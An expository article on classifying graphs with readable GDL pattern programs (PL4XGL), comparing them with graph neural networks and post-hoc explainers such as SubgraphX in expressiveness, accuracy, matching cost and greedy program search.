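# Readable Programs as Graph Classifiers: How They Are Synthesised and What They Cost in Accuracy

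## Graph learning, black-box networks and readable models

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Graph learning is the branch of machine learning that makes predictions about graphs, such as molecules, citation networks, hyperlinked web pages and databases of facts. For about a decade the standard tool has been the graph neural network (GNN), which often predicts well but without an explanation. A smaller line of work replaces the network with short programs, each describing a pattern that a graph may contain. A computer searches for these programs, guided by labelled examples. People can read them, and the program that makes a prediction also explains it. How much accuracy this approach loses is still an open question.

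### Graphs and tasks

Networks and programs both take a featured graph as input. This is a set of nodes and directed edges in which every node and edge has a vector of numbers. *PL4XGL* (Jeon, Park and Oh, 2024) introduced the first system to classify graphs with programs of this kind. The paper represents a featured graph as $G = (V, E, F_V, F_E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E \subseteq V \times V$ is the set of edges. Row $i$ of the matrix $F_V$ holds the vector for node $i$, and $F_E$ holds the vectors for the edges in the same way.

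In a molecular graph, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. MUTAG, a small collection of molecules used in nearly every study, gives each atom one number for its element (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and so on) and each bond one number for its type (single, double, triple or aromatic). Other collections give each atom a vector of nine numbers. A chemical bond has no direction, so software can store it as two edges, one in each direction.

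Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) list the usual graph learning tasks in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, three of which matter here. Node classification gives a label to each node, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. Graph classification gives one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Link prediction predicts whether an edge exists between two nodes, or what type it has. A typical use is filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as labelled edges between people, places and things.

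### Message passing and pooling

A GNN begins with the feature vectors, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and rewrites them over several rounds of message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, split round $k$ into two steps:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$. The first step boils the neighbours' vectors down to one vector, and the second merges that with the node's own. After one round an atom's vector depends on the atoms bonded to it, and after $k$ rounds on every atom within $k$ bonds. For node classification the network reads a label off the final vector $h_v^{(K)}$. Graph classification needs one more step, pooling (also called readout), which turns all the node vectors into a single vector for the graph:

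$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\big)$$

The readout is often just a sum, a mean or a maximum. A few ordinary network layers then turn $h_G$ into a label.

Three architectures recur as baselines, and they differ mainly in the aggregation step.

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. For each node $v$, a GCN layer adds up the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours, dividing the vector of each node $u$ by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. It then applies a matrix of learned weights and a nonlinear function. The divisors depend only on the graph's edges, so training cannot change how much each neighbour contributes to the sum.

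Xu and colleagues' graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum over a node's neighbours: $h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}\big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\big)$, where MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. The sum preserves counts, whereas the mean is the same for two identical neighbours as for three.

The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), uses a learned function to compute a weight for each neighbour of a node from the vectors of the two nodes. The weights for a node's neighbours add up to 1, and one neighbour can count for far more than another even if both have the same number of links.

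These choices can greatly affect accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested networks on 2,000 Reddit discussion threads in which every node had the same feature, so the networks could distinguish the two classes only by how the nodes were connected. GIN classified 92.4% of the threads correctly, while the same network with a mean instead of a sum classified 50.0% correctly, no better than chance.

Pooling loses information about individual atoms. Suppose the final vectors in a three-atom molecule are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1). Sum pooling gives (3, 4), as it does for a different molecule with vectors (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The layers after pooling receive only the total, so they must give both molecules the same label, and nobody can work back from the total to the atoms that produced it. Examining the individual atoms' vectors is of limited help, because each vector already mixes in information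 from other atoms. After four rounds in a molecule of 18 atoms, about the average in MUTAG, a single atom's vector may depend on most of the molecule.

Jeon and Park (2025), in *GDLNN*, argue that this blending loses structural information and so hurts both accuracy and explanation. The claim about accuracy needs qualifying, because Xu and colleagues proved that, for collections of bounded size drawn from a countable set of features, a suitable function can give every collection a different sum. A well-trained network could therefore avoid collisions like the one above, although message passing still fails to separate some graphs. The problem with explanation remains even if $h_G$ retains everything, because the information is encoded in a form that only the later layers use. Standard explanation tools rank a classifier's inputs by importance, and here they might report that coordinate 17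 of $h_G$ most influenced the decision. A chemist can't use that, since coordinate 17 doesn't correspond to any particular arrangement of atoms.

### Explaining a network after the fact

The common response is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate procedure to probe it after each prediction. Researchers on graph programs use SubgraphX as their standard of comparison. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the procedure, which takes one graph and one prediction and searches for the connected subgraph that contributed most to the output, up to a size set by the user.

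SubgraphX starts from the whole graph and deletes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a deletion disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. There are too many deletion orders to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search. It descends repeatedly from the full graph to a small subgraph (20 times in the published experiments), favouring deletions that scored well before but still exploring rarely tried ones.

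The score comes from cooperative game theory. Take a candidate subgraph $G_i$, say a carbon ring, and treat it as one player in a game. Each nearby atom outside the ring is another player. For any group $S$ of those outside atoms, the ring's contribution is

$$m(S, G_i) = f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)$$

where $f$ is the probability that the network gives to the class it originally predicted. If the network outputs 0.9 with the ring and $S$ present, and 0.4 with $S$ alone, the contribution is 0.5. Atoms that are supposed to be absent stay in the graph with all their features set to zero. A weighted average of $m$ over every possible group is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among players. The number of groups grows exponentially, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random ones instead.

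By its own test, SubgraphX is quite good at finding parts of the input that matter to the network's output. On 50 molecules from BBBP, a drug dataset, removing the subgraph it chose changed the output by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer, two older methods. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule.

It is less clear whether SubgraphX finds the reason for the network's prediction. It treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Those inputs include molecules with some atoms blanked out, which were absent from the training data and which the network may handle quite differently from real molecules. SubgraphX also always returns a small connected subgraph, even when no such subgraph can express the rule the network has learned. For example, the network might in effect compare the number of oxygens with the number of chlorines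 across the whole molecule, or respond to the absence of something. Even when SubgraphX highlights the right ring, the user can't tell whether any ring would have had the same effect, or only a ring of that size with those atoms attached.

Checking such explanations is hard too. MUTAG has no record of the correct explanations, so Yuan and colleagues compared theirs with chemical knowledge. Carbon rings and NO₂ groups are known to be associated with mutagenic compounds, and SubgraphX picked out carbon rings in the two molecules they display. This agreement is evidence about the network only if the network learned the chemistry. If it relied on an accidental pattern in the dataset instead, a chemist would think a faithful explanation was wrong and might accept an unfaithful one.

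Jeon and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A separate procedure produces the explanation, which is not guaranteed to match how the model made its prediction. They are promoting an alternative, but the objection holds without it. They compare the two approaches on fidelity and sparsity. Fidelity is the drop in agreement with the original prediction when the model gets only the explanation subgraph, so 0 is best. Sparsity is the average share of nodes that the explanation leaves out.

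### Models that people can read

An inherently interpretable model needs no second procedure to explain its decisions, because its own decision procedure is open to inspection. For example, a classifier might consist of one rule: label a molecule mutagenic if it contains a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. The explanation for a mutagenic label is then the rule and the three atoms that satisfied it, which is exactly what the classifier used to assign the label.

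This guarantee covers only what the model did. The rule itself may still be a coincidence of the training data with no chemistry behind it, though a chemist can at least see the rule and object. Readability also varies. A pattern of four atoms is easy to understand, but a pattern of thirty, or a model that weighs five hundred small patterns at once, can be inspected only in principle.

Somebody or something has to write the rules, and in this field the work falls to program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Spreadsheet software that works out a formula from two or three cells the user has filled in is a familiar example. Program synthesis has three parts:

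- a language, which fixes what programs are possible (here, patterns of nodes and edges with allowed ranges for their features);
- a specification, which states what the program must achieve (here, a set of training graphs or nodes with their labels);
- a search procedure, which works through candidate programs and keeps the good ones.

The spreadsheet formula has to fit every example. Molecule data is messier, and often no short pattern picks out all the mutagenic compounds and nothing else, so Jeon and colleagues search for programs with high scores rather than perfect ones. Training a neural network is also a search, but its weights are continuous, so it can use a gradient to find which changes will improve the result. That doesn't work for programs because they change in discrete steps, such as adding a node or removing an edge.

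The accuracy lost by using a readable model can then be measured as a gap, the test accuracy of the best black-box baseline minus that of the readable model, on the same data and the same split into training and test sets. In Jeon and Park's experiments on ENZYMES, a protein dataset, the best network, GCN, reached 65.9% and PL4XGL reached 50.0%, a gap of 15.9 points. On MUTAG, the best network reached 94.0% and PL4XGL reached 100%, a gap of −6 points, though the test set had only about 19 molecules.

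The training split matters when comparing accuracies. For Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, Kipf and Welling trained on 140 labelled papers, while Jeon and colleagues trained on 80% of the network. The difference in accuracy between these two set-ups would mostly reflect the extra labels.

### The datasets

The table lists the few datasets that come up repeatedly. The rows from MUTAG to BA-2Motifs are for graph classification, and the remaining rows are for node classification within a single large graph. The sizes come from Jeon and colleagues and from Jeon and Park.

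| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes (average per graph) | Classes | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 2 | Mutagenic effect on *Salmonella* bacteria |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 2 | Mutagenic or not, in a larger collection |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 24.0 | 2 | Whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier |
| BACE | 1,513 | 34.0 | 2 | Binding to the human enzyme beta-secretase 1 |
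| HIV | 41,127 | 25.5 | 2 | Whether a compound inhibits HIV replication |
| PTC | 344 | 14.2 | 2 | Carcinogenic in rats or not |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 29.8 | 2 | Whether a compound inhibits the growth of human tumour cells |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.0 | 2 | Enzyme or not |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 32.6 | 6 | Main class of enzyme |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 25.0 | 2 | Which of two five-node shapes the graph contains |
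| BA-Shapes | 1 | 700 | 4 | Top, middle or bottom of a "house", or outside it |
| Tree-Cycles | 1 | 871 | 2 | Part of a tree or of a six-node ring |
| Wisconsin, Texas, Cornell | 1 each | 183 to 251 | 5 | Student, project, course, staff or faculty page |
| Cora | 1 | 2,708 | 7 | Class of document |
| Citeseer | 1 | 3,327 | 6 | Class of document |
| Pubmed | 1 | 19,717 | 3 | Class of document |

Even basic statistics vary between papers. Xu and colleagues report an average of 25.5 nodes per graph for PTC, also with 344 compounds.

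In PROTEINS, a node is a stretch of the folded chain (a helix, a sheet or a turn) rather than an atom. BA-2Motifs, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles are artificial. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method of generating random graphs in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. BA-Shapes consists of a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. Because people planted the shapes that determine the labels in these artificial datasets, explanations can be checked against a known pattern, which real molecules lack.

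In the web-page and citation graphs, each node has a vector of 500 to 3,703 entries that records which words appear on the page or in the paper. Papers tend to cite papers of the same class, a property called homophily. The web-page graphs are heterophilic, meaning that linked pages tend to belong to different classes, as when a student's page links to a course page. Navuluru and colleagues note that standard message passing implicitly assumes homophily, and it does worse without it.

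## A language for describing patterns in graphs

Jeon and colleagues write their patterns in the Graph Description Language (GDL). A GDL program lists some nodes and edges, gives ranges for their features, and ends with a line that names the target. It has no loops and carries out no steps; it describes an arrangement that a graph either contains or doesn't. The language is small enough to set out in full, and its small size explains much of what its programs can and can't express.

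### Nodes, edges and a target

A node description introduces a variable and gives one interval for each number in the node's feature vector. If nodes have two features, `node x <[3, 4], [1, 2]>` describes a node whose first feature is between 3 and 4 and whose second is between 1 and 2, inclusive. An edge description such as `edge (x, y) <[5, ∞]>` requires an edge from x to y whose features lie in the given intervals. A missing bound defaults to −∞ or ∞, so `node z` alone describes any node.

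The target line specifies whether the program picks out nodes (`target node y`), edges (`target edge (x, y)`), or whole graphs (`target graph`). Jeon and Park, who classify only whole graphs, omit this line.

Here is a complete program, adapted from the PL4XGL paper, for graphs with one feature per node and one per edge. The order of the descriptions makes no difference to the meaning:

```
node y <[0.5, 1.0]>
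node x <[-∞, 0.3]>
edge (x, y)
node z
edge (y, z) <[5, ∞]>
target node y
```

Read aloud in English, it describes every node with a value between 0.5 and 1.0 that has a predecessor with a value of at most 0.3, and also an edge with a value of at least 5 leading to some third node. (A node's predecessors are the nodes with an edge pointing to it.)

A program is this easy to read only if its features mean something to the reader. In a citation network where each feature stands for a word, for example, a reader needs the word list to interpret an interval on feature 812.

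### Valuations

To test a program, a computer tries to put real nodes in place of its variables. A valuation $\eta$ is one such assignment, and it must give a different node to each variable. It satisfies a node description for $x$ if the features of $\eta(x)$ fall inside the intervals. It satisfies an edge description for $(x, y)$ if the graph has an edge from $\eta(x)$ to $\eta(y)$ with features inside the intervals. The meaning of a program with descriptions $\bar\delta$ and target node $x$ is then a set of nodes:

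$$[\![\bar\delta\ \text{target node } x]\!] = \{\, v \in V : \text{some } \eta \text{ satisfies all of } \bar\delta \text{ and } \eta(x) = v \,\}$$

If the target is the whole graph, the program matches whenever at least one satisfying valuation exists.

We can run the program above on a graph with four nodes, $v_1$ to $v_4$, whose values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The graph has four edges: $v_1 \to v_2$ with value 9, $v_2 \to v_3$ with −5, $v_2 \to v_4$ with 6, and $v_4 \to v_3$ with −8. Only $v_1$ has a value of 0.3 or less, so x must be $v_1$. The only edge out of $v_1$ leads to $v_2$, whose value of 0.5 just falls inside the interval for y. That leaves $v_3$ and $v_4$ as candidates for z. The edge from $v_2$ to $v_3$ has a value of −5, which is too low, but the edge to $v_4$ has 6. The only satisfying valuation is therefore x → $v_1$, y → $v_2$, z → $v_4$, and the program matches only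 the node $v_2$. If the last line were `target edge (y, z)`, the program would match the edge from $v_2$ to $v_4$ instead.

Different variables must match different nodes, so a program can require at least two of something, or any other minimum number, by repeating its description. For example, a program for a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens has one variable for the nitrogen and two for the oxygens. If both oxygen variables could match the same atom, the program would match any molecule with a nitrogen–oxygen bond.

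Nodes can match a GDL program even if they have other neighbours, or edges between them that the program doesn't specify. GDL has no way to require that two nodes are *not* linked.

### More and less general programs

Jeon and colleagues put programs in order by what they match:

$$P \sqsubseteq P' \iff [\![P]\!] \subseteq [\![P']\!]$$

A program $P'$ is at least as general as $P$ if it matches everything that $P$ matches. Deleting z and its edge from the example program leaves "every node with a value between 0.5 and 1.0 that has a predecessor with a value of at most 0.3". Over all possible graphs, this shorter program is strictly more general than the original. Both match only $v_2$ on the four-node graph, but if the value on the edge from $v_2$ to $v_4$ were 4 instead of 6, the original would match nothing and the shorter program would still match $v_2$.

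Deleting a description or widening an interval never removes matches from a program, and the opposite edits never add any. The most general program for node classification is `node x`, `target node x`, which matches every node. Many pairs of programs cannot be ordered by generality. For example, a program that matches molecules containing nitrogen is neither more nor less general than one that matches molecules containing chlorine, because some molecules contain nitrogen but no chlorine and others contain chlorine but no nitrogen. A search procedure can use the order to make a program more or less general, one small edit at a time.

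### Intervals and fixed subgraphs

Explanation tools such as SubgraphX return a subgraph with fixed feature values. Any such subgraph is also a GDL program in which every interval has zero width, so a node with the value 1.0 becomes `<[1.0, 1.0]>`. Some GDL programs, however, are not equivalent to any single subgraph. For example, one GDL program can describe a path of three nodes, each with a value anywhere in [0.0, 5.0], but each node of a subgraph has only one value.

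A single program can describe infinitely many subgraphs when features are real-valued, but only a finite, though often long, list of them when features take a few categories. For example, MUTAG has seven elements and four bond types, so an unconstrained path of three atoms covers 7³ × 4² = 5,488 labelled subgraphs, counting mirror images separately.

One program that PL4XGL learned for BA-Shapes describes a chain of three nodes in which both ends have at least 12 links and the middle node can have any number. The program matches 97% of the nodes outside the houses, and 99% of the nodes it matches are outside them. A subgraph with exact link counts would match only a small part of this group, because the hubs of a random network have different numbers of links.

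Intervals suit quantities better than categories. MUTAG codes carbon as 0, nitrogen as 1 and oxygen as 2, followed by fluorine, iodine, chlorine and bromine. The interval [1, ∞] means "anything but carbon", and [3, ∞] happens to pick out the halogens. But the numbering is arbitrary, and no interval covers carbon and oxygen without nitrogen, so "carbon or oxygen" takes two programs. The end points are constants, so a program can't compare two nodes with each other, and "two linked atoms of the same element" needs a separate program for each element.

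*ProgNet* (Jeon, Park and Jang, 2026) compares GDL with Cypher, a language for querying graph databases that also describes patterns by constraints. Unlike GDL programs, Cypher queries can count matches and test for the absence of a pattern.

### Matches survive additions

A GDL program matches a graph if a suitable valuation exists. Adding nodes or edges without changing the existing features keeps that valuation suitable, because it still assigns different nodes to the variables, the edges it needs are still there, and every feature is still inside its interval. Logicians call this property monotone, meaning that a larger graph can gain matches but never lose them. The guarantee that PL4XGL's explanations always have the best possible fidelity also relies on monotonicity.

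The same argument rules out many other programs, including any that matches exactly the molecules without nitrogen. Such a program would match benzene. By monotonicity, it would still match after a nitrogen atom was attached to the benzene ring, even though the molecule would then contain nitrogen.

For the same reason, GDL can't describe "more oxygens than chlorines", an example Jeon and colleagues give. A molecule with two oxygens and one chlorine has this property, but adding two more chlorines removes it. GDL also can't describe "exactly two oxygens" or "every neighbour is a carbon".

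The language cannot express "most of my neighbours share my label", for two reasons. The first is the same obstacle as before, since adding enough neighbours with other labels turns a majority into a minority. The second is that programs can use only features, whereas the labels of test nodes are what the classifier has to predict. Jeon and colleagues attribute PL4XGL's low accuracy on citation networks to this limitation.

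These limits apply to a single program, and to any set of programs in which one match is enough for a yes. A ranked list in which the highest matching program decides can do more. For example, if "contains nitrogen" (answer no) ranks above "contains carbon" (answer yes), the list answers yes for molecules with carbon and no nitrogen. A ranked list can also compare counts up to a limit. To test whether a molecule has more oxygens than chlorines, with at most ten of each, the list starts with "at least ten chlorines" (no) and "at least ten oxygens" (yes), then repeats the pair for nine, and so on down to one. If nothing matches, the answer is no. PL4XGL does let the highest-scoring match decide, but its scores come from the training data, which doesn't guarantee the order these examples need.

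Another way to express absence is to encode it in the features. In BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, a node's only feature is its degree, the number of links it has. An upper bound on degree rules out further links, so [2, 2] means two neighbours and no third. PL4XGL's program for the bottom of a house describes two linked nodes, each with a degree of exactly 2. If one of them gains a link and its degree is recomputed, the pair no longer matches. This doesn't contradict monotonicity, which holds only while the existing features stay unchanged.

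This workaround is only partial. A bound on degree limits the total number of neighbours, but expressing "no nitrogen neighbour" would need a feature that counts nitrogen neighbours, which someone would have to think of in advance.

### Comparison with message passing

Are these limits the price of readability, or do neural networks share them? Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which yes-or-no questions about a node a message-passing network can answer. Their yardstick is graded modal logic. A formula in this logic can test a node's colour (here, its element), combine tests with "and" and "not", and require that at least $N$ neighbours satisfy another formula. For instance, "a carbon with at least two oxygen neighbours and no nitrogen neighbour" is

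$$\text{C}(x) \wedge \exists^{\geq 2} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \text{O}(y)\big) \wedge \neg \exists^{\geq 1} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \text{N}(y)\big)$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that $x$ and $y$ are linked. Barceló and colleagues proved that if a property is expressible in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "all", then some message-passing network computes it exactly when graded modal logic can express it.

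One direction of the proof is a method for building the network from the formula. Each part of the formula gets its own coordinate in the node vectors, which is 1 at nodes where that part is true and 0 at other nodes. To test for at least two oxygen neighbours, the network sums the oxygen coordinate over the neighbours, subtracts 1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Nested conditions take one round per level.

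No single GDL program can express the last part of the formula, "no nitrogen neighbour". Networks can also compute some patterns that first-order logic cannot express. *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) defines a modal logic in which counts appear in linear inequalities, and shows that every formula has an equivalent network. "More oxygen neighbours than chlorine neighbours" is one such inequality. Comparing totals for a whole molecule is easier still, because sum pooling gives the total number of each element and the next layer subtracts the chlorines from the oxygens. A simple network can therefore compute "more oxygens than chlorines", which no GDL program can express.

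GDL programs can, however, distinguish some graphs that message passing cannot, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate triangles of the same nodes. All the node vectors start out equal, and because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each round of message passing keeps them equal. Pooling the six vectors therefore gives the same result for both graphs, whatever the weights. A GDL program with three variables linked in a triangle matches the two triangles but not the ring.

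Even a chain of four nodes tells the two graphs apart, because the variables must take different nodes and a triangle has only three.

*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) explains the cause through unravelling. Unravelling a graph from a node means listing every path of up to $L$ steps from that node, including paths that double back, and arranging them as a tree. A network with $L$ rounds gives the same answer on this tree as on the original graph. Unravelling turns a cycle into ordinary branches, so the network cannot detect that a path has returned to its starting point.

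Their paper also studies networks whose yes answers don't change under any injective homomorphism, a map that sends different nodes to different nodes and preserves edges and positive labels. A GDL valuation is nearly such a map. The paper proves that these networks are equivalent to graded modal logic without "not", and to monotonic networks, in which larger inputs never produce smaller outputs. Like GDL programs, monotonic networks can't express exact counts or parity.

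The results apply to graphs with yes-or-no node features and no edge features. In that setting, every yes from a monotonic network depends on a limited number of nodes near the target, which can be arranged in only finitely many ways. A finite set of GDL programs can therefore reproduce any monotonic network, but the triangle shows that monotonic networks can't reproduce every GDL program. Ordinary networks and GDL overlap in what they can express, but each can express things the other can't.

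Barceló and colleagues add a readout to every round, which also gives each node a summary of the whole graph. Networks with this readout can compute every formula of C2, a logic with two variables and counting, including conditions on nodes far away or in a separate part of the graph. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that they can also compute some first-order properties outside C2, and *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that plain sums are enough for this. Exactly what these networks can compute is still an open question. A readout doesn't solve the triangle problem, though, because it only summarises six equal vectors.

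Two cautions apply to all these results. First, features in the data can make up for what a network can't detect, as they can for GDL. For example, if the data records whether each atom is in a ring, the network can use that information directly. Second, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, just as the existence of a good program doesn't mean that a search will find it.

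### The cost of matching

GDL programs can detect rings because matching keeps track of which node in the graph each variable stands for. This takes a lot of computation, because a program with $k$ node variables has $n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)$ possible valuations in a graph of $n$ nodes, or roughly $n^k$ when the graph is much larger than the program. With nine variables and a molecule of 18 atoms, there are about 17.6 billion.

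Instead of trying every assignment, a sensible matcher places one variable and then follows the program's edges, so that each new variable can only take a neighbour of a node already in use. If no atom has more than four neighbours, a connected nine-variable program needs at most 18 × 4⁸ attempts, or about 1.2 million, and the feature intervals eliminate most of those early. This shortcut is much less effective in graphs with hubs that have hundreds of links.

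No known algorithm is fast for every program and every graph. A program with $k$ unconstrained nodes, all linked to one another, matches exactly when the graph contains a clique of size $k$, and finding cliques is NP-complete. For programs of a fixed size, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph, but the exponent can be as large as the number of variables in the program. By comparison, a round of message passing needs one pass over the edges.

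PL4XGL took 17 minutes to classify the test nodes of Pubmed, while a GNN took 0.1 minutes. Jeon and colleagues attribute the longer time mainly to the number of programs that PL4XGL has to try.

### Origins in program analysis

GDL has a forerunner outside graph learning, a system called Graphick, which was introduced in *Learning Graph-based Heuristics for Pointer Analysis without Handcrafting Application-Specific Features* (Jeon, Lee and Oh, 2020). Pointer analysis estimates which objects in memory a program's variables may refer to, without running the program. Analysing every method call precisely takes too long, so an analyser needs a rule for choosing which ones to analyse precisely. Experts used to write these rules by hand. Graphick learns them from a graph in which each node is an object and each edge leads from an object to one that its methods create.

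Graphick's patterns already use intervals, but only on the numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. Each pattern describes a node, a chain of predecessors leading to it and a chain of successors leading away. In the paper's small example, the analyser should treat two objects, C1 and C2, precisely. The pattern that isolates them is "a node with a predecessor that has at least two outgoing edges and a successor that has at least two incoming edges". Without the condition on the predecessor, the pattern also matches two objects that don't need precise treatment. Graphick scores a pattern by the share of its matches that are correct, and its search starts from the most general pattern and refines it. PL4XGL uses a similar score, and one of its two search methods also starts from the most general pattern.

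The PL4XGL paper doesn't cite Graphick, but slides from a talk by its lead author, *Data-Driven Static Analysis* (Jeon, 2023), place both systems on one timeline and label the step to graph learning "Generalization". GDL generalises Graphick's language by allowing any numerical feature, on edges as well as nodes, and patterns of any shape. Graphick's patterns were chains that could use the same node twice, and a message-passing network that treats incoming and outgoing edges separately could compute all of them. GDL added rings and the requirement that a pattern's nodes match different nodes in the graph, which put some of its programs beyond message passing.

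## Searching for good programs, and how long it takes

GDL allows infinitely many programs, since a pattern can have any number of nodes and an interval can have any end points. PL4XGL cannot score them all, so it starts from one program and improves it through small edits, repeating this search separately for every item in the training data.

### One search per training item

With 150 molecules in the training set, PL4XGL runs 150 searches. Each search takes one molecule and its label, and returns one program that matches that molecule. Jeon and colleagues use the same four steps for nodes, edges and whole graphs:

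1. Start with a program that matches the item.
2. List the programs that differ from the current one by a single edit.
3. Discard any that no longer match the item. From the rest, keep those that score higher than the current program, and those that score the same but are strictly more general.
4. If any are left, make one of them the current program and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the current program.

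The 2024 paper leaves the choice in step 4 open. Jeon and Park, who reuse the algorithm, always take the highest-scoring program.

The searches don't depend on one another, so a computer with many cores can run them in parallel. But no step evaluates the programs as a set. One of the programs for MUTAG matches 77% of the mutagenic molecules and none of the non-mutagenic ones, yet PL4XGL runs a full search for every training molecule that this program matches.

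### The quality score

A program's score for a label is close to its precision, the share of its matches that have the label:

$$\text{Score}(P, \ell) = \frac{|[\![P]\!] \cap T_\ell|}{|[\![P]\!]| + \epsilon}$$

Here $[\![P]\!]$ contains the training items that the program matches, $T_\ell$ contains the training items with label $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a positive constant.

The constant $\epsilon$ lowers the score most for programs that match few items. Suppose program A matches five molecules, all correctly, and program B matches 100, of which 95 are correct. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.95. With $\epsilon$ at 1, A drops to 0.83 and B to 0.94. With $\epsilon$ at 10, the scores are 0.33 and 0.86. A larger constant therefore favours programs that match many items, even if they make a few mistakes. This guards against patterns that fit a handful of molecules by accident.

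Jeon and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10 for each dataset and kept whichever gave the best accuracy on the validation set (the tenth of the data reserved for choosing settings). Jeon and Park replaced the 10 with 1% of the number of training graphs, which is about 35 for Mutagenicity.

A large constant also puts programs for rare labels at a disadvantage. With $\epsilon$ at 10, a program for a label with 20 training items can score at most 20/30, or 0.67. A program for a common label that makes 40 mistakes in 200 matches scores 160/210, or 0.76. Since the highest-scoring match decides the label, an item that matches both programs would get the common label, even if the rare label's program made no mistakes in training.

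### Top-down search

PL4XGL has two versions of the search, which differ in where they start and which edits they make. The top-down version starts from the most general program and makes it more specific. Each edit adds a node with an edge linking it to the pattern, adds an edge between two existing nodes, or narrows one of the intervals. To narrow an interval, PL4XGL cuts it at the median of the training values and tries the lower and upper parts as separate candidates.

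Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of four nodes, $v_1$ to $v_4$, whose values are 1.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The edges are $v_2 \to v_1$, $v_2 \to v_4$ and $v_3 \to v_4$. Nodes $v_1$ and $v_4$ have label 1, and the other two have label 2. The goal is to find a program that matches $v_1$, with $\epsilon = 1$.

The starting program, `node x`, matches all four nodes. Two of them have label 1, so it scores 2/(4 + 1) = 2/5. There are four possible edits:

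- "A node with a predecessor" matches $v_1$ and $v_4$ and scores 2/3.
- "A node with a successor" matches $v_2$ and $v_3$. It misses $v_1$, so the search discards it.
- "A node with a value of at least 0.8" matches $v_1$ and $v_3$. It scores 1/3, which is worse than the starting program.
- "A node with a value of at most 0.4" matches $v_2$ and $v_4$, and also misses $v_1$.

Only "a node with a predecessor" remains. The search stops because no program can score higher: with only two nodes labelled 1, the score can't exceed 2/(2 + 1).

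### Bottom-up search

The bottom-up version starts from the most specific program, which is the whole training graph written as a program, with one variable for each node and every interval shrunk to the exact value in the graph. Each edit removes a node and its edges, removes a single edge, or replaces one end of an interval with −∞ or ∞.

For $v_1$ in the same graph, the starting program has four variables and three edges. It matches only $v_1$ and scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Removing the variable for $v_3$ leaves the score at 1/2 but makes the program more general, so the search accepts the edit. The paper omits the next five edits, but they can be reconstructed. Removing the variable for $v_4$ leaves "a node with value 1.2 that has a predecessor with value 0.2", which still scores 1/2. Dropping the lower bound on the target node lets $v_4$ match as well, which raises the score to 2/3. The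 last three edits drop the remaining bounds without changing the score. The search ends at "a node with a predecessor", the same program that the top-down search found, because any further edit would lower the score to 2/5.

Only one of those six edits raised the score. The search accepted the other five because they made the program more general, which step 3 allows. In top-down search, all edits make the program less general, so the search can accept only those that raise the score, which is a serious handicap.

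Jeon and colleagues chose between the top-down and bottom-up versions by performance on the validation sets. Top-down search did better at classifying nodes and bottom-up search at classifying graphs. In their experience, top-down search is good at finding important feature values and bottom-up search at finding important structures.

There is also a practical reason for this division. The starting program for a molecule has perhaps 20 variables. For the whole of Cora, it would have 2,708 variables, each with 1,433 intervals, and a search that removes one interval end at a time would need millions of edits to make it readable.

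Bottom-up search also uses only part of the language. Each interval starts as a single value, and the search can only widen it by removing a bound entirely. An interval that starts at 1 can therefore only end as "exactly 1", "at most 1", "at least 1" or "anything". It can never become [1, 2], which means "nitrogen or oxygen" in MUTAG. Top-down search can produce such intervals by cutting twice.

### Where the search gets stuck

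Both versions are greedy, meaning they take an acceptable edit whenever one exists and never undo it. A greedy search can end at a local optimum, a program that no single edit improves even though a better program exists. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it is hard even to check whether a given program is the best one.

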